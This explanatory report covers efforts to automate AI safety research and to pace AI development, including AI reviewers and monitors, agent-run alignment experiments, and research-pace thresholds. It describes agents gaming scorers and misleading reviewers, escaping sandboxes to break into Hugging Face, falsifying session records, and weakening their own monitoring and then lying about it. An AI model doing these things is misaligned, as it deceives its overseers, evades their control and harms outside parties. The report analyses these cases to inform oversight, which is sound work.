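To test an AI reviewer, a company needs some cases with known answers. It can plant errors and measure how many the reviewer catches, as it would with a human reviewer, at least for errors like the planted ones. Research conclusions are harder to test this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests using finished research projects that are too recent for the model to have seen. It also suggests giving non-experts AI help on tasks that only experts can judge easily, then comparing their answers with the experts' to see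 whether the help makes them more accurate.

The worker and the reviewer must also make different mistakes. Suppose each AI reviewer catches 70 percent of errors on average. In the right-hand column, a fifth of the errors are invisible to all the reviewers, perhaps because they are copies of one model, and each reviewer catches 87.5 percent of the rest:

| Number of AI reviewers | Errors left if reviewers miss them independently | Errors left if reviewers share a blind spot |
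|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 2 | 9 percent | 21 percent |
| 3 | 3 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 | Almost none | 20 percent |

Shared mistakes also make a body of safety research look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, imagine ten AI-written papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose a scheming model would pass each paper's test half the time, a safe model would always pass, and the model was equally likely to be either before testing. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that lets any model pass, the chance of scheming is still about 9 percent. Such a shared assumption could arise without any AI system deliberately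 sabotaging the research.

Finally, the reviewer should have no stake in the outcome. An AI reviewer has no financial stake, but its training may have rewarded agreement, or the agent whose work it reviews may influence it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that when agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave instructions that made the reviews much less critical. Misleading write-ups also persuaded some reviewers that an agent had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating. AI reviewers did reasonably well on fairly simple cases when a person asked for a critical review and told them not to trust the write-up. A company should therefore choose the reviewer itself, write its instructions, and give it the actual work instead of the agent's summary.

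### Automated review and monitoring

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they can enter the company's codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on its past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had escaped every check in use at the time and caused incidents on claude.ai.

However, Anthropic presents these as mistakes that its engineers missed in their own code. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can catch human errors, but weaker evidence that Claude can catch Claude's errors, which matters more now that Claude writes over 80 percent of the code. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which people have to spend time investigating.

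Companies use AI to monitor agents as well as to review their output. OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 to examine tens of millions of its internal agents' interactions for actions that go against users' intentions or company policy, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. OpenAI has also built a monitor that follows an agent's whole session, which helps catch violations made up of steps that look harmless individually. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing power needed for monitoring at 20 percent during development.

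Many monitors depend on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that this evidence may become less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on tools that inspect the network's internal activity instead.

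### Agents as safety researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did safety research themselves. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small public models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The weak model labeled the examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learned from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

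Gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling were 80 percent, a student that reached 70 percent would have recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and recovered 97 percent. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

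The agents were not obviously cheaper than people. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem. That time would cost about $17,000 at the $150 an hour that a later Anthropic study paid its human participants. The agents got a much better result for similar money, but the comparison is uneven because they could invent new methods, while the researchers had only tuned old ones.

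People also made the score that the agents tried to improve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has a single, objective measure of success. People also gave each agent a different starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

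The methods' results varied in other settings. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics problems and 47 percent on coding, while the second best recovered 75 percent on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, accuracy improved by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple setup was partly responsible, and they tested only one idea at that scale.

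The agents also tried to cheat. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others tried many random variations and kept whichever happened to score highest. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they fixed one, the agents found others. Anthropic detected and disqualified the cheating entries, but a company that relied on the score alone would have accepted some of them as discoveries.

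### A broader test

Anthropic's follow-up dealt with some of these weaknesses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception, flattery of users and help with harmful requests. Each kind had three to five tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The researchers also kept one test hidden and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

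The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26 percent for flattery to 96 percent for exploiting flaws in how a goal is measured. For all ten behaviors, the top method also improved scores on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to somewhat larger models.

The agents' methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviors that the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues think the result supports dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents finding promising methods and people refining them. An earlier version of the paper had a less cautious title, *Automated Researchers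 Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

The most relevant trial for supervision used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training. This trial is much closer to real development than the April experiment. But the 65 percent comes from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 used to choose the best of more than 50 attempts, so it is probably somewhat too high. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

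An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the reviewer that approved their code, and the final check on suspected cheating. The 2.4 percent therefore includes only cheating that one copy of the model could detect in another, and the true rate may be higher.

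### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

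Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, so they could pass anyway. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had misunderstood the scorer and gained nothing.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, along with internal credentials, a database and some source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorized software changes that had reached users. The agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

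OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI discovered its agents' role only after a security alert on July 19, eight days after the break-in. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't realize what this meant.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, the main failure was that OpenAI had not turned the monitors on. But OpenAI refined its monitoring techniques while studying this incident, so the monitors may do less well on an unfamiliar incident.

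OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff are called in for the most severe alerts and should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strongly, paused some training, and began training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

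The investigators found that about 7 percent of the session records they evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified. The agents did this to fool the automated scorer, but the same trick could mislead an AI reviewer, so monitors need records that agents can't change.

The agents also influenced one another. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated, then continued when another posted what looked like permission. A few refused to take part. A company can't count on AI reviewers to stay independent if the agents they supervise can send them messages.

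The break-in was one of many reported incidents. Fortune reported that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The two cases were much smaller than the break-in, but they threaten the proposal more directly because a company can't rely on a monitor that agents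 can weaken, or on an agent's own account of what it did.

### Whether safety training carries over

Better training would leave monitors with less misconduct to catch, but training that works in one situation may fail in another. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as people intend, "often generalizes poorly." Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

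OpenAI got a similar result when it trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the two kinds of document led to similar scores on realistic chat and agent tests. Training on the bad examples made behavior worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but that effect tended to disappear after the model's later training in reasoning.

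Some methods generalize better to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas, even though the test was very different from the training. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that such training makes the test less useful as a warning, because the measured behavior disappears while the underlying problem remains.

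This makes it hard to judge whether automated safety research is succeeding. Agents that try hundreds of methods against a fixed set of tests may mostly find methods that raise scores on those tests rather than improve safety. The hidden test in Chen and colleagues' study reduces this risk but can't remove it, because a dangerous behavior that nobody has thought to test for wouldn't affect the scores on either the visible or the hidden tests.

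### Whether safety research speeds up as much as capability research

There is no good measure of how much AI has sped up safety research. METR could estimate that capabilities were growing about twice as fast at Anthropic because capability indexes exist, but there is no equivalent index for safety. Chan and colleagues noted in March 2026 that it was unclear whether AI had raised productivity by a different amount on safety teams than on other teams. Comparisons of AI's effect on safety and capabilities research therefore rest on a few experiments and on arguments about the nature of the work.

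The case for an equal or larger speed-up is strongest for known problems. Much safety research consists of writing code and running experiments, as capability research does. These experiments can be small: each method in Chen and colleagues' main study trained for about 30 minutes on one processor. A chip shortage would therefore hold back this work less than research that needs very large models. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor. A company can also assign more agents to safety, but it can't quickly hire thousands of experienced safety researchers.

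Bowkis and colleagues argue the opposite. A capability researcher can train a model, test it, and learn quickly whether a change helped. A safety researcher can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster, so someone has to judge what indirect tests imply about its behavior in the real world. People are unreliable at some of these judgments. Training AI systems on human approval teaches them to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice.

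Chen and colleagues share part of this concern, despite their results. Serious failures may appear only when agents work for days. Each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes, and safety could improve more slowly than capability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI speeds up tasks that can be clearly scored tenfold, and that these tasks make up 80 percent of capability research but only half of safety research. By Amdahl's law, capability research then goes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times. Extra agents can't close that gap, because the other half of safety research depends on human judgment. Moving experienced people to safety research could help.

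The difference may be smaller in practice, because capability research also involves judgment, and agents have done badly at open-ended projects in both areas. But Anthropic expects the bottleneck in safety research to shift from proposing ideas to designing good evaluations. When METR had models design evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Current evidence suggests that AI greatly speeds up fixing known safety problems, but helps much less with finding unknown ones or deciding whether a model is safe.

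Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the speed of safety research separately from that of other research, starting with capability tests and staff surveys that distinguish the two. Anthropic's staff survey would have been more useful for this purpose if the company had published separate figures for its safety teams.

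## Deciding when to slow down, and who checks

If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, a company can slow its capability work until safety research catches up. To do that in time, it needs a threshold set in advance and a way to tell when it has crossed that threshold. Slowing down is expensive, which gives the company a motive to conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold yet, so someone outside the company has to be able to check.

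### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for AI research automation. Some depend on how fast AI progresses and others on what a model can do:

| Company and policy | Threshold based on pace | Threshold based on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Twice the baseline pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase | A model that could stand in for all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
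| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, through the use of AI | AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

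A company that doubled its pace could meet Anthropic's test but would still be far from meeting OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. Google DeepMind's wording leaves the company to decide what "substantially" means.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its pace threshold. OpenAI plans to have a supervised automated researcher in March 2028, so it seems to consider its own threshold some way off. In August it warned that its model Astra might reach a "critical" level, but that warning was about cyberattacks.

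### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions of Anthropic's pace test. A year must bring as much progress as two years at baseline. The baseline is both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" all this for the test to apply, so it does not have to wait for the doubling to happen.

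The choice of baseline alone can decide the result. If the fastest sustained stretch before AI helped much were a fifth faster than METR's baseline, METR's factor of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on this subject more than once. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR replied that the report did not adequately support that conclusion (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic has since revised the threshold, a change listed in the introduction to its August *Risk Report* (2026).

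In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2." It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR, which saw the private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. From the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97, which amounts to 23.6 months of progress in a year, against a threshold of 24. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

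In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. Cotra, who had not seen the private evidence, argued the next day that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

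Anthropic's own position changed within about two weeks, in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the last decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

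Basing an early warning on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores improve only after a company has done the research and trained the model. A rule based on scores will always be late. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they can a score. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it removed its forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment.

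Crossing the threshold has not so far committed Anthropic to slowing down. Under the policy, Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

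### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more direct kind of limit. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain pretraining loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki thinks loss suits this purpose because it has tracked major advances. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the levels on OpenAI's test data:

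| Loss | What happened or may happen |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | A model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities |

OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, compared with almost three years at the rate of the previous years. If the recent rate continues, developers have little time to agree on a limit above that range.

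Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A developer can alter the measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A cap on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

The first drawback is easy to see in the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from Kaplan's post:

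| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train the next model.

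Kaplan would still use loss, but he wants to combine it with measures of general capability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the danger but harder to measure. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows how much people can disagree about the speedup.

Pachocki had raised some of the same problems himself, including that loss doesn't account for progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat. Companies want their models to do well on most tests, but this limit would give them a reason to make a strong model look weak. Their deliberately silly example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary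 text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick at all.

A cap on training runs also leaves companies free to keep improving their methods. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, six months under a cap would leave a company with methods about 2.4 times as efficient as those in its last big model. The next model after the cap could get the whole improvement at once, which would make the jump more abrupt. Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang. Someone could also steal or leak the methods before the cap ends.

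They still support the proposal because a later burst of progress would have to do a lot of harm to outweigh the extra time, and because companies can improve a flawed standard once it exists. But they think reinforcement learning on today's base models may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would have to limit more than pretraining. They would also restrict research on pretraining methods and have a third party test every company's models on the same data. Pachocki's post does not say who would judge compliance.

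Limits on training compute are the main alternative, but they have become less effective. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan has since disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations this year would need about 1.7 × 10^25 next year, so a fixed compute limit would permit stronger models every year.

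### What slowing down has cost and achieved

OpenAI tried slowing down after the break-in at Hugging Face. In August 2026, it paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models lasted two weeks, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. OpenAI then kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and test its safeguards.

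The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Its second-quarter revenue had grown by 18 percent, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the next model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later ones. In November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that a further pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost," according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), an article in The Rupture Brief. OpenAI has not given a figure for that cost.

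The effect on research as a whole was smaller than the word "pause" suggests. When OpenAI later restricted the computing power for one class of models, about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other classes. The restriction may still have been worthwhile, since it applied to the models that worried OpenAI most. But research on the other models could continue, and methods developed on one class of models often work on another.

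Anthropic's delay was longer. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

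Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. More than nine-tenths of the delay therefore seems to have no effect on when those capabilities arrive.

Most of the gap comes from the difference between delaying one training run and delaying research. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. They mainly lose the new model's help for those weeks. If that model would have made research 6 percent faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. The 6 percent is invented, but the example shows how a long delay to one model can cause only a short delay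 to later work. Other companies also keep going, and one of them might reach the dangerous capabilities first.

By the same calculation, the 14-day wait adds less than a day of delay per model. Dangerous capabilities would arrive six weeks later only if every company near the frontier stopped all capability research for six weeks.

But a delay can do more than postpone later models. If Anthropic spends the six weeks fixing its security, it will train the next model behind better defenses, even if the model after that arrives almost on schedule. The forecast doesn't include that benefit, and Anthropic hasn't yet published enough to show whether the delay produced it.

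### Outside assessors

Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that its August pause was what the company described. 刘 reports that some online commentators suspected the pause was marketing, or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. There is no evidence for either suspicion, but outsiders may not be able to tell a safety pause from a failed run.

Assessors who work inside a company can tell the two apart if the company lets them see enough and publish what they find. The terms of access and publication have varied a good deal, even between METR's reviews of Anthropic. For a review of misalignment risk, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. They expected better terms in future because Anthropic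 had by then announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

METR got far more data for its study of research acceleration but had to leave out most of the best evidence. It was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This keeps the omissions from misleading readers, but they still have to trust METR's judgment.

Publishing the redacted details of how a company doubled its pace might help other developers do the same, which could speed up the race that the assessment was meant to help control. A government body or a standing group of assessors could see the evidence without publishing it, but several such groups would need to see it before anyone could compare their judgments.

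Tests that don't depend on a company's records are another check. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine cybersecurity evaluation and had behaved in ways that might be deceptive. An outside tester with access to a model can find that kind of problem but can't measure how fast the company's research is going, because that requires data on experiments, staff and unreleased models.

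Kaplan supports placing evaluators inside companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share-offering document as a promise to do this whatever its competitors do. An evaluator already inside a company when the pace changes could report the change within weeks. METR's study took eleven weeks, and by the time it appeared, the models it assessed for July were almost four months old.

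### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties:

| Law | Main duties |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
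| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

These duties concern plans and accidents, so a company whose research doubled in speed without an accident would have no incident to report. California's law comes closest to covering research automation, because it requires large developers to send summaries to the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But it does not require them to measure how much those models speed up research, and the summaries don't go to the public.

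California also requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives a voluntary threshold some legal force. But a company may revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and that gives it a reason to promise less in the first place.

Model size also matters because some duties in California, such as publishing a report at release, apply to each frontier model, which the state defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Kaplan's figures count compute the same way the law does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, though Anthropic would still have its company-wide duties if it had trained even one model above it.

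The penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The Illinois audits could matter more, because an auditor could ask how a company measures research automation and whether it followed its own policy. But the audits won't begin until 2028, and according to most forecasts made after METR's assessment, AI systems will have taken over a large part of AI research by then.

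### Whether to slow down at all

Larsen and colleagues think the case for slowing down is already clear. They argue that developers can't yet reliably align, control or secure their most capable models, and that society isn't ready for recursive self-improvement. Kaplan's aim is narrower: "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Both positions are stronger because evidence of an acceleration can come late. Anthropic admits it has missed one before, so a company that waits for certainty may act only after the period when slowing down would have helped most.

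Slowing down delays the benefits of better AI. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper and to help with alignment and with defenses against dangerous systems. During a pause in training, people would still have existing models, and new drugs would still need years of trials, so delaying frontier models by a few months would delay many benefits by less than that. But even a short delay can be fatal for a patient whom an earlier treatment would have saved.

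The point about alignment is harder to answer, because pausing the strongest models could deprive safety researchers of their best tools. Companies can partly avoid this by restricting what the models are used for. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for instance, applies only to capability research. Someone then has to decide which projects are capability research and which are safety research, and work on making agents more reliable could be either.

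Companies also fear that their rivals won't slow down. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to competitors if it does not get AI to improve AI, and that it won't pace development alone. Anthropic delayed a training run a month later anyway, so that position is not absolute. But a company's lead limits how long it can pause. If its closest rival is three months behind, pausing alone for six months would put it three months behind that rival, which may be less careful. Agreements between companies would solve this only if each could verify what the others were doing, since a company that suspects cheating has good reason to cheat too.

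Such agreements may be illegal. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

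Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree to hold back products could use that permission to keep prices high. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits individually. This may carry less legal risk than a joint agreement, but it also gives each company less assurance that the others will keep to the limits. A limit set by law would avoid both problems, at least for companies subject to that law.
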